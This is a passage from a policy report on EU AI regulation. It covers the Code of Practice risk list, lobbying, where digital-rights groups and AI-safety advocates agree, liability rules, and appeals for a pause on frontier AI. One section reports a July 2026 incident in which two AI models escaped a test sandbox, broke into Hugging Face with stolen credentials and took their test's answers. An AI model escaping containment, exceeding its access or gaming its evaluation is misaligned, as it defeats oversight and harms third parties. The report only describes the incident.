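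Other evidence supports the complaint about access. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as work on the Code neared its end. The US government also applied pressure. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

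Corporate Europe Observatory also found possible conflicts of interest among the consultants who helped the AI Office. For example, the French firm Wavestone had worked with Microsoft, and the think tank CEPS had several big technology companies as paying members. The two lobby watchdogs complained to the European Ombudsman in June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The concern is legitimate but explains little about the risk list, because insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, and CEPS had published a paper attacking the fear of superintelligence.

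If lobbying removed discrimination from the list, fear of extinction was probably not the main reason. Google and Microsoft argued that the draft went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. Companies can use that argument against any duty, including one to prevent catastrophes.

### The drafters and Yoshua Bengio

The AI Office chose independent experts to write the Code. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on assessing systemic risk, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the group on governance. They wrote the safety chapter with six vice-chairs.

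Several of them had worked at safety institutes or in related research. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes Nitarshan Rajkumar as a co-founder of the British institute and Alexander Zacherl as one of its early staff. Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI. But Schaake had signed the civil society statement at Bletchley that asked governments to act on harms they already understood.

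Bengio, a signatory of the extinction statement, attracted the most attention. Bareis and colleagues cite his appointment as an example of how the existential-risk narrative influences policy. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that he also led the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence that discusses bias, privacy and environmental harm as well as loss of control. They thought the Code should have treated these risks just as seriously.

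His appointment gave a safety advocate a prominent role, but it does not explain why discrimination was removed from the list. Bengio's working group dealt with safeguards and Samwald's with risk assessment, although the two worked closely together. The same chairs had presented the second draft, in which discrimination was on the compulsory list. Their backgrounds did not change between December and March, so something else must have contributed, such as lobbying or a different reading of the law.

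### The case for a short list

The drafters wrote in the third draft that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", naming the data protection regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Discrimination often depends on how an employer or public authority uses a model, and the AI Act has separate rules for such uses.

In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs also argued that the chapter's duties should apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing threshold, and wanted the Commission to find a better way to identify the most advanced ones.

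Safety advocates can add that other laws do little to make developers check, before release, whether a model could escape human control or help someone kill thousands of people. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents have strengthened this argument because they involved both cyber offence and a partial loss of control.

This is a good reason to keep the four risks compulsory, but a weaker one for leaving out discrimination, because the second draft included it alongside loss of control and weapons. A fifth compulsory risk would have taken providers more time and money, but they could still have tested for the other four.

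### Do other laws reach harms that begin in the model?

The laws that the drafters named cover some of these harms, usually by placing duties on someone other than the model's developer. CDT examined these laws and found gaps in every one.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to finished systems. In the welfare office described earlier, they would apply to the company that built the system for assessing claims. That company has to manage risks to claimants' rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the company may be unable to remove it. Its duty to check data for bias does not cover the model's training data unless it also developed the model.

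A product built on the same model may also fall outside the high-risk categories. The rules for those categories would then not help anyone the product treats unfairly.

GDPR applies when a model contains or processes personal data, which regulators have to decide case by case. It is also poorly suited to dealing with a model that has learned a general prejudice from millions of texts. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act regulates the most powerful platform companies and has no rules on fundamental rights.

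The welfare office and its supplier can test the model, have a person check each decision, or buy a different model. They also have to obey ordinary equality law, whatever software they use. But if fifty cities use the same model, each city's supplier has to find the same fault separately, and only the developer can correct it at the source. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares models to car engines. Governments set safety standards for the engine rather than certifying each type of car that uses it.

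CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against people who used it. This weakens the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. One dialect of English is a narrow basis for a general rule. Still, a provider with similar results would find it hard to dismiss discrimination at the third step under the final Code.

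### The delay of the high-risk duties

When the drafters pointed to the Act's other chapters in March 2025, most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The July 2026 amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as welfare, hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

The sixteen-month delay badly weakens the practical side of the drafters' argument. Until it ends, a claimant treated unfairly by a biased system cannot rely on the rules that were supposed to make a compulsory check of the model unnecessary. The GDPR and equality law still protect her, but they mostly help after the harm, and she may not know an AI system was involved.

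The delay in other rules doesn't affect the legal side of the argument. If discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, the delay doesn't change that. The drafters also finished months before the EU changed the dates, although in June 2025 some governments were already discussing a pause.

Lawmakers did fill one gap with a separate rule. The amendment's ban on apps that make fake nude images of people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). This supports the drafters' view that the Code need not cover everything. But Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had pointed out that developers are often the only ones able to find and remove abuse images in their training data, and a ban on apps does not by itself require them to check for such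 images.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have two years to comply, according to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, so their deadline is August 2027. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider under these rules.

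EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still ask a signatory why it had set aside the risk of discrimination.

Whether it will do so depends on how it reads the definition. The chairs asked it to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities, which would make it easier for providers to dismiss discrimination. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team working on the Act to 200. If it had too few staff, the AI Office would probably check the four named risks first, because it is easier to prove that a provider skipped a required assessment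 than that it made a bad judgement about an optional one.

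## Where do the groups and safety advocates want the same rules?

Digital-rights groups and safety advocates agree most closely that AI developers should have binding obligations, because both consider voluntary commitments too weak. Many of their demands for transparency and independent testing also match. Both call for liability rules, but they want different ones. The rights groups have campaigned against police and border uses of AI largely without the safety organisations.

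### The 2023 dispute over self-regulation

In November 2023 the two camps opposed the same plan. Negotiators trying to finish the AI Act could not agree on rules for foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers. Spain, negotiating for the member states, proposed a "tiered approach", with transparency duties for all foundation models and stricter duties, such as adversarial testing and outside audits, for those with the greatest impact. The talks stalled on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept stricter rules, according to Jascha Bareis in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

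The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation". Agence Europe reported that developers would follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets with their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that they would at first face no sanctions. Binding rules would cover only products built on the models. Bareis writes that the governments acted under pressure from two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a think tank that promotes open technology, called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). They argued that a rule is either mandatory or self-imposed.

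Rights organisations objected mostly in their own names. The Italian digital-rights group Hermes Center wrote to Italy's government and parliament with five other non-profits (The Good Lobby, Privacy Network, StraLI, Period Think Tank and Gender & Policy Insights). *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, an article from their campaign, Don't Spy EU, said self-regulation violated "every citizen's digital rights". Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) urged France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying the negotiations, and also demanded public accountability for AI used by police and migration authorities. That spring, AlgorithmWatch had called for rules on general-purpose AI in the same text that dismissed talk of doom as a "red herring".

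On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued point by point against the plan to exempt foundation models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also opposed the exemption.

Some individuals from different sides signed the same texts. In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, quotes two open letters against self-regulation, one of them to the German government. He names himself, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Marietje Schaake as signatories. Bengio and Hinton had signed the extinction statement, Schaake had just signed the Bletchley participants' call for action on known harms, and Marcus wasn't sure that runaway AI was "really a thing". He names only these five, so it isn't clear from his account whether EDRi, Access Now or any safety organisation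 signed too.

The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, signed a letter supporting the Spanish proposal, according to its *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. Two other texts came mainly from academics. On 26 November, the AI4People Institute sent the leaders of France, Germany and Italy a letter with eighteen signatories, including a director at Deloitte, a former lobbyist for DIGITALEUROPE and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. No digital-rights or AI-safety organisation signed it. In the other text, *A Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, Ghezzi, Köszegi and colleagues wrote that self-regulation had failed with social media and would fail again with AI.

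Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and the Future of Life Institute among the groups that wanted binding requirements. Their shared position isn't evidence of a joint campaign.

Digital-rights groups and safety advocates argued, in almost the same words, that only the developer can correct a fault in the model itself, because only the developer knows the training data and the design of the safeguards. The letters that Marcus quotes add that strict duties would fall on fewer than 20 developers worldwide, each with more than $100 million in capital, while self-regulation would leave thousands of European businesses to manage faults they couldn't repair. The AI4People letter points out that voluntary codes also reward companies that spend nothing on complying with them.

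The critics got most of what they wanted. *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (Fox, 2023) reports that on 8 December negotiators agreed on binding transparency and documentation duties, with compulsory evaluations and stronger cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The letters were not the only reason, since Parliament had wanted binding rules for months and by late November the Commission had offered a compromise that kept some of them. Fortune (2023) called that compromise "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted.

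### Six demands compared

| Demand | Digital-rights groups | Safety advocates | How far they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Training data, energy use, and a public register of where authorities use AI | Training data, abilities and foreseeable risks | In detail on models, but not on uses |
| Independent testing | Outside evaluators who also look for discrimination | Outside tests before a model goes on sale | In much of the detail |
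| Incident reporting | An authority that takes complaints | Talks between regulators and developers about releases | In heading at most |
| Whistleblower protection | Not a prominent demand | Protection as part of frontier oversight | No clear match |
| Liability | Compensation without proof of fault | Developers pay for harm they could have foreseen and prevented | In heading only |
| Enforceable law | Binding duties | Binding duties | In detail on foundation models |

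Keller and Warso wanted every developer to disclose how it trained its models and what data and resources it used. The Future of Life Institute supported the European Parliament's similar list of disclosures, which also covered a model's limitations and its results on standard tests. The institute thought the three governments' data sheets would change little, because many companies already published such sheets without outside checks.

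The rights groups also want to know where organisations use AI. On 30 November 2023 five Swiss organisations, including AlgorithmWatch CH, set out their demands in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Zivilgesellschaftliche Grundsatzforderungen zur Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz und automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen*. They wanted public authorities to keep open registers of their AI systems and to assess the systems' effects. A welfare claimant could learn from such a register that a model had been used on her file, which she would never learn from the developer's documentation. The Future of Life Institute's paper contains no similar demand.

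On independent testing, the institute wanted compulsory internal and external tests to decide whether a model was fit for the European market. The March 2025 letter about the Code of Practice made a closely related demand, objecting that evaluators would examine only the risks a developer had chosen. ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society both signed it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience signed the Bletchley participants' statement, which asked for compulsory testing. The two sides agree on the need for testing but would probably give evaluators different priorities. A safety researcher with one month of access to a model might spend it testing for cyberattack risks, while an equality lawyer would want some of that month spent testing for discrimination.

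Incident reporting normally means that a developer has to tell an authority when its system has caused serious harm. The Swiss groups' closest demand is for an authority that collects complaints and opens investigations. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) proposed an EU AI Office that would consult civil society when discussing planned releases with developers. Someone who has lost her benefits could use the Swiss complaints system but could hardly use a consultation about an unreleased model. The AI Act covers more of this ground, because its definition of a serious incident includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Anyone who defends the Act as a whole therefore defends a reporting rule that serves both the digital-rights groups and the safety advocates.

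The clearest call for whistleblower protection came from individual scientists. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Hinton and 22 others signed a letter with a policy supplement that asked for it. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023) reports that the supplement also proposed licences, a registry of AI systems and powers for regulators to audit or pause development. It is hard to find a similar demand for whistleblower protection from Europe's digital-rights groups. They may see less need for one, because the EU has had a whistleblower directive since 2019 and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act.

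### Who should pay for harm?

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission expected "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. On 7 April, six organisations protested in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) and asked the Commission to start work on new rules immediately.

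The letter gives two examples of people who would struggle to prove their case under existing law: a consumer who suspects that an insurer's AI discriminated against her, and a citizen who lost benefits after a system assessed him as a risk. Neither can see inside the system, so neither can easily show that a mistake by the company or authority caused the harm. The six organisations therefore wanted liability without proof of fault. The withdrawn directive would mostly have helped claimants to prove fault.

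They also explained why the EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not be enough, even though it applies to AI. The directive does not let people claim against a bank, insurer or public body that used someone else's system, and it does not cover harms such as discrimination.

In their October 2023 letter, the scientists called for companies to be liable for harms from frontier systems "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented" (BusinessLIVE, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*, 2023). This wording could leave the insurance customer with much of her old problem, because she might have to prove that the developer could have foreseen and prevented the discrimination. The rule would not apply to the insurer that turned her down unless it had also developed the model, and a simpler scoring program might not count as frontier AI.

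The scientists' version suits a different purpose, which is prevention. A developer that expects to pay for a foreseeable disaster has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody ever brings a claim. In *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, Davies reports on a 2023 poll for Control AI, which campaigns against catastrophic risks. More than 80% of 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that create models to be liable, rather than users or the small businesses that deploy them.

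The two versions of liability could be combined. A claimant could sue the insurer, which she knows, and the insurer could recover what it paid from the developer if the model caused the harm. But if a law moved all liability to developers, she would have to sue a company in another country whose product she has never seen.

Pour Demain, a think tank that works on advanced AI, was one of five signatories of the Swiss text, which suggests reversing the burden of proof and letting associations bring cases on behalf of those affected. Its signature is some evidence that safety-minded organisations can accept the rights groups' approach.

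### Four letters from 2025 and 2026

The table gives the signatures on four later letters. A "no" means only that an organisation is missing from the list of signatories.

| | Liability, April 2025 | Against delaying the AI Act, July 2025 | Against the AI Omnibus, spring 2026 | UK AI bill, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlgorithmWatch | No | Yes | Yes | No |
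| Access Now | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARTICLE 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BEUC | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open Rights Group | No | No | No | Yes |
| Privacy International | No | No | No | Yes |
| The Future Society | No | Yes | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | No | No |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | No | No | No | No |

No safety organisation signed the liability letter. Its signatories were ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, CDT Europe, Enforce, Mozilla and the consumer organisation BEUC. EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now did not sign it either, but that does not mean they opposed compensation. Three months later they signed a text that mentions the directive's withdrawal alongside complaints about how the Commission was carrying out the AI Act, and describes the directive as an attempt to protect people harmed by AI. The Future Society also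 signed that text.

The letter of 9 July 2025 against delaying or reopening the AI Act was the clearest joint action between the main European rights groups and a safety organisation. EDRi published it with the signatures of 43 organisations and nine individuals. It was addressed to three members of the Commission when some governments and companies wanted to "stop the clock" on the Act because technical standards were late. The signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for the delay. They also complained that the Commission had not set up the advisory forum that gives civil society a formal role under the Act, although more than 30 organisations had sent the Commission recommendations a year earlier.

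The July letter is weak evidence that the camps had settled their differences. It asks the Commission to enforce an existing law, so the signatories didn't have to agree on a new list of risks, and it does not mention extinction or loss of control. The Future Society was also far outnumbered by rights, consumer and disability organisations. Still, it publicly signed a text that mainly defends fundamental rights, which goes further than private agreement.

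No safety organisation from the table was among the forty groups that signed a spring 2026 letter against the AI Omnibus, the amendment that later postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The letter, published by Amnesty International, asked the EU to reject the amendment because the Commission had produced no impact assessment and because Parliament's proposed changes would have weakened the protection of patients from faulty or discriminatory medical AI.

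The Future Society's absence is weak evidence of a split. Of the 43 organisations behind the July letter, only about 20 signed again in 2026. BEUC, CDT Europe and Corporate Europe Observatory were among those that did not, though all three have long criticised weaker rules for technology companies. An organisation may hear about a letter too late, write its own, or object to a single paragraph. Some groups, including ones that disliked most of the amendment, may have found the demand to reject all of it too strong.

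The latest letter concerns Britain, which still has no general AI law. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, asks Prime Minister Andy Burnham for an AI bill based on human rights. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had published a report on the subject two months earlier, and the government had missed the 14 November deadline to reply.

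The ten signatories come from Glitch, 5Rights Foundation, Action for Race Equality, Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE, the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy, Open Rights Group, Privacy International, Public Law Project and the Trade Justice Movement. None of the three safety organisations signed, although one of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is British and works on government policy.

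The letter calls for mandatory duties for everyone from developers to users, bans on AI that is incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator with enough power and money. It also calls for Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and for the bill to contain no exemptions that weaken protection.

A safety advocate could support the mandatory duties and the regulator as written. A day before the rights groups' letter, the AI Security Institute's directors had published a warning to Burnham about the limits of current safety techniques. The letter doesn't mention this warning or frontier models. Burnham therefore received two good reasons for legislation within two days, from people who had apparently not coordinated.

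### Where agreement stops

The groups and safety advocates differ most on police and border uses of AI. Amnesty's November 2023 statement, the Swiss demands and the December 2026 letter all call for bans or strict controls on some of these uses. The Future of Life Institute's November 2023 paper does not mention police, borders or facial recognition, because its subject is frontier models and a camera system can recognise faces at a demonstration without one. But organisations concerned with advanced AI can still support such bans, as Pour Demain did when it signed the Swiss demand to ban biometric mass surveillance in public.

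The camps also differ on redress for individuals. The British letter includes the right to an effective remedy among the three principles it takes from the parliamentary committee. Safety organisations concentrate on prevention, but better testing of future models won't repay a family that has already lost its housing benefit.

Another disagreement is about which models should carry the heaviest duties. The AI Act's computing threshold suits people who worry about the most capable models. According to Marcus, even Bengio called the criterion under discussion in 2023 imperfect and wanted regulators to refine it over time, but he thought some criterion was far better than leaving foundation models out.

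Researchers focused on rights prefer rules that cover a wide range of AI systems. A brief by Amba Kak, Timnit Gebru and others, published by the AI Now Institute with more than 50 supporters, asked the EU to define general-purpose AI broadly enough to include more than chatbots. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* makes the same request. Concern about discrimination explains much of this preference, because a small, cheap model can reject thousands of job applicants as unfairly as a large one.

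Keller and Warso proposed a middle way in which all models would meet basic transparency duties, and those that well-resourced organisations use at scale would meet stricter ones. The stricter duties could apply to a fairly weak model with millions of users, but might not apply to a dangerous one that a laboratory had finished and not yet released, so a test based on use can't replace a threshold based on ability or computing power.

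Digital-rights groups disagree about open models, which anyone can download and change, both among themselves and with safety advocates. Open Future had worked on its proposal with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and two groups that build open models. They wanted lighter duties for independent developers, who often lack the staff to meet the same requirements as Google. Mozilla also asked the EU to recognise the benefits of open-source AI, and the Don't Spy EU campaign wanted Italy to protect its open-source companies. Open models let outside researchers look for bias without asking a company's permission, and they reduce dependence on a few American firms.

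The Future of Life Institute argued that restrictions on developing and distributing a technology can reduce the damage it does "even if it falls into the wrong hands". Developers who release a model openly give up much of that control, because users can then remove the safeguards. Yet Open Future accepted stricter duties for large commercial developers and did not ask for a complete exemption. The final Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, which is close to what Open Future proposed. However, *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) criticised how the deal treated both open-source AI and foundation models, though it otherwise welcomed the deal.

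### Do the reasons have to match?

The two camps often want the same rule for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute opposed self-regulation partly because models might give people instructions for malware, weapons or pathogens. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) focused on corporate power, describing how large technology companies used privileged access to officials to resist rules for foundation models. Keller and Warso did not want another dominant technology to develop without public scrutiny, as they thought social media had.

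In December 2023 Bareis accused technology companies of using an "alarmist and messianic narrative" to pressure regulators, and he later led the critical review of 81 papers on existential risk. Yet he and Bengio insisted within days of each other that the AI Act must cover foundation models.

The two camps also share more reasons than their rhetoric suggests. The Future of Life Institute warns in its paper that biased training data will lead to discrimination whatever product developers do. It also worries about market concentration and cites an association representing 45,000 small and medium-sized digital businesses. Some of this may be tactical, since legislators who doubt that AI could help someone make a pathogen may still care about small firms. But the arguments are sound regardless of motive, and rights groups use them too.

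Digital-rights groups and safety advocates can work together to block a proposal even when their reasons differ. The Franco-German-Italian plan threatened everyone who wanted binding duties, so nobody had to decide whether pathogens or discrimination mattered more. The two sides' differences matter more once officials write the details. Both can support a rule that developers must assess systemic risks but disagree about which risks to list. The Code of Practice made assessing discrimination optional.

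Governments can also give one partner what it wants and make the other wait, as the July 2026 amendment roughly did. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which rights groups had spent years demanding, but left the main duties for the most capable models in force. An organisation that cares only about catastrophic risk could accept that result. Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament have signed an open letter to von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen that asks the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia. Rights groups would gain something from such enforcement, but it would not restore the postponed protections.

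A lasting coalition would therefore need some members to defend rules that matter mainly to others. The Future Society and Pour Demain did this in March 2025 by joining the protest against the Code's third draft, even though that draft had kept the assessment of catastrophic risks compulsory. Rights groups could in return support compulsory tests for loss of control. They would need to agree only that a company should check for the risk before exposing other people to it, not that extinction is likely.

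## Do the groups support a pause or ban on frontier AI?

None of EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now is known to support a general halt to frontier models, though all three have long campaigned for bans on particular uses of AI. AlgorithmWatch criticised the first big proposal for a pause in 2023. In September 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium, but it is unclear whether any of the three groups signed.

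### The pause letter of March 2023

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for an "immediate pause" of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop voluntarily. The letter soon had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

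Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch objected that a pause would serve private individuals without a democratic mandate, and above all their profits. Her point about democracy is a fair criticism of a voluntary pause, because company heads would have decided when it began and ended, but it doesn't apply to a moratorium that a parliament enacts.

The point about profits is weaker, because at least one leading developer would probably have endorsed a pause if it had expected to earn more from one. When Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented, and an Anthropic spokesperson said only that it was helpful to debate different approaches to safety. Andrew Ng, who runs an AI company, called a six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". Musk may have expected to gain from a pause, since he founded a rival to OpenAI that year.

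Access Now dismissed the idea of language models seizing power, so it had little reason to want a pause on safety grounds. A pause in training would not have removed the systems it worried about, which police forces and welfare offices were already using.

### Bans on uses and bans on models

The groups accept bans in principle. They spent years asking the EU to prohibit facial recognition in public places, and rights organisations have since made similar demands about AI in warfare. In June 2026 a coalition published a joint statement, the Association for Progressive Communications' *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, which objects that AI speeds up military attacks and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

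These bans restrict the police forces, armies and employers that use AI, whatever software they have, while a frontier pause would restrict developers, whatever customers want the model for. A ban on fraud scoring in welfare would protect the claimant described earlier even if her benefits office planned to use a very simple program. A frontier pause would leave the office's existing system running. But a ban on fraud scoring or facial recognition could not have prevented the break-ins of July 2026, which happened while developers were testing their own models.

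The reasons for a ban and a pause also differ. Many opponents of facial recognition in public spaces want a permanent ban because they think the technology violates rights even when it works perfectly. Supporters of a frontier pause mostly fear that developers can't control their models or stop criminals from misusing them, and would lift the pause once somebody had solved those problems.

### Three appeals from 2025 and 2026

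At the United Nations on 22 September 2025, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced an appeal for international limits on AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a think tank that had signed two letters with rights groups earlier in 2025, manage the call. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement.

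The organisers suggest examples of both kinds of ban, but don't insist on any particular red line. They suggest prohibiting mass surveillance, social scoring and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. They would also ban AI that can copy itself without permission, or that people can't switch off after losing control of it. They cite the AI Act's list of banned uses, which the rights groups had fought for, as a precedent.

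This makes the appeal the closest of the three to the groups' own programme. Still, the organisers report that the same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Mass surveillance and discrimination are not among them. A digital-rights group could reasonably fear that diplomats would drop its main demands to get a deal, much as the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice made discrimination an optional risk to consider.

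EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Privacy International and Open Rights Group were not on the list of signatories in July 2026. Some of their European allies were, including Connected by Data, Thibaut Bruttin, the head of Reporters Without Borders, and Beeban Kidron, the founder of the children's rights group 5Rights.

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans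 at most cognitive tasks. Such a prohibition would leave today's models on sale. Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

The signatories Hardin names are scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, and none represents a European digital-rights group. The best-known human-rights figure among them is Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who also signed the red-lines appeal. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, is another signatory. The institute presented this political range as a strength, but an organisation that defends migrants against surveillance might not want its name next to Bannon's.

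*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), announced in March, sets out principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. The organisations displayed on its website are mostly American and include unions such as the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer group Public Citizen, Christian organisations, and safety advocates such as ControlAI and PauseAI. None of the six European groups above is among them.

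Rights advocates signed these appeals, but hardly any of Europe's main digital-rights organisations did. Their absence is weak evidence of what they think of the proposals. The superintelligence statement mostly publicised individual names, and the declaration was aimed largely at Americans. Absence from the red-lines appeal is stronger evidence because that appeal was global, open to organisations and in line with many of the groups' demands, though a group may still have had other reasons not to sign.

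### The Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a slowdown

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gave the case for a halt a concrete example. Two of its models escaped from a closed test environment, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The models used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into the AI platform Hugging Face and take the answers to their cybersecurity test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

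On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down AI development if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

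Amodei went further on 12 September and called for companies to coordinate a slowdown. Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Müller's old worry about mandates applies to this proposal, because three executives would be discussing among themselves how fast to build a technology that affects everyone.

Two European campaigns took the warnings to the EU. In August, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asked EU institutions to lead efforts towards a temporary pause until companies could prove to independent evaluators that their systems were safe. WeMove Europe is a general campaigning organisation, and its petition also asks for stronger data protection and legal liability, as well as a global treaty. One of its complaints is that AI helps to put innocent people in handcuffs.

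The other petition, *só a Europa tem escala para travar a corrida descontrolada à superinteligência* (2026), came from Iniciativa CpC, a small Portuguese citizens' group for cybersecurity. It responded to two researchers with ties to Anthropic who had warned that AI could kill everyone. The group did not treat their estimates as scientific truth, but it thought a warning from inside the industry deserved a response. It argued that neither the United States nor China will stop the race on its own, and that only the EU has the market size and legal instruments to impose rules anyone can verify.

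The Commission can take a dangerous model off the European market, but it can't stop a company in California from training the model or using it internally. The July break-in began with an internal test.

### The call for a global moratorium

On 29 September 2026, civil society organisations and experts issued a joint statement demanding a complete halt. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* puts the number of supporters at more than 60. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement, which the Nigerian press-freedom group signed with other members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression organisations.

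It is unclear who drafted the statement and which European digital-rights groups, if any, signed it. The signatories say they work on digital rights, labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, the environment and civil liberties. The text links to a joint statement on Access Now's website about AI in warfare, which suggests that the drafters knew Access Now's work but doesn't show that Access Now signed.

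The signatories give both existential and present-day reasons. They cite experts who warn of an existential threat to humanity. They also say, presenting these harms as something they have documented themselves, that AI is already enabling mass fraud, speeding up surveillance and weapons systems, spreading misinformation, destroying entry-level jobs and concentrating wealth and power.

The signatories also use the companies' own warnings. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch saw such warnings as a way to distract the public, but the signatories treat the developers' acceptance of a slowdown as "a significant admission" that safeguards have fallen behind. Their argument does not depend on Amodei or Altman being sincere. If a company says its product may be too dangerous to develop at full speed, a regulator can hold the company to that statement.

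A democratic argument links the two sets of reasons. The signatories say a handful of private companies must not decide "what level of danger the public should accept". Müller made a very similar complaint about people without a mandate, but used it to argue against a pause. The signatories use their argument to support one because their pause would come from governments.

The demands address three audiences:

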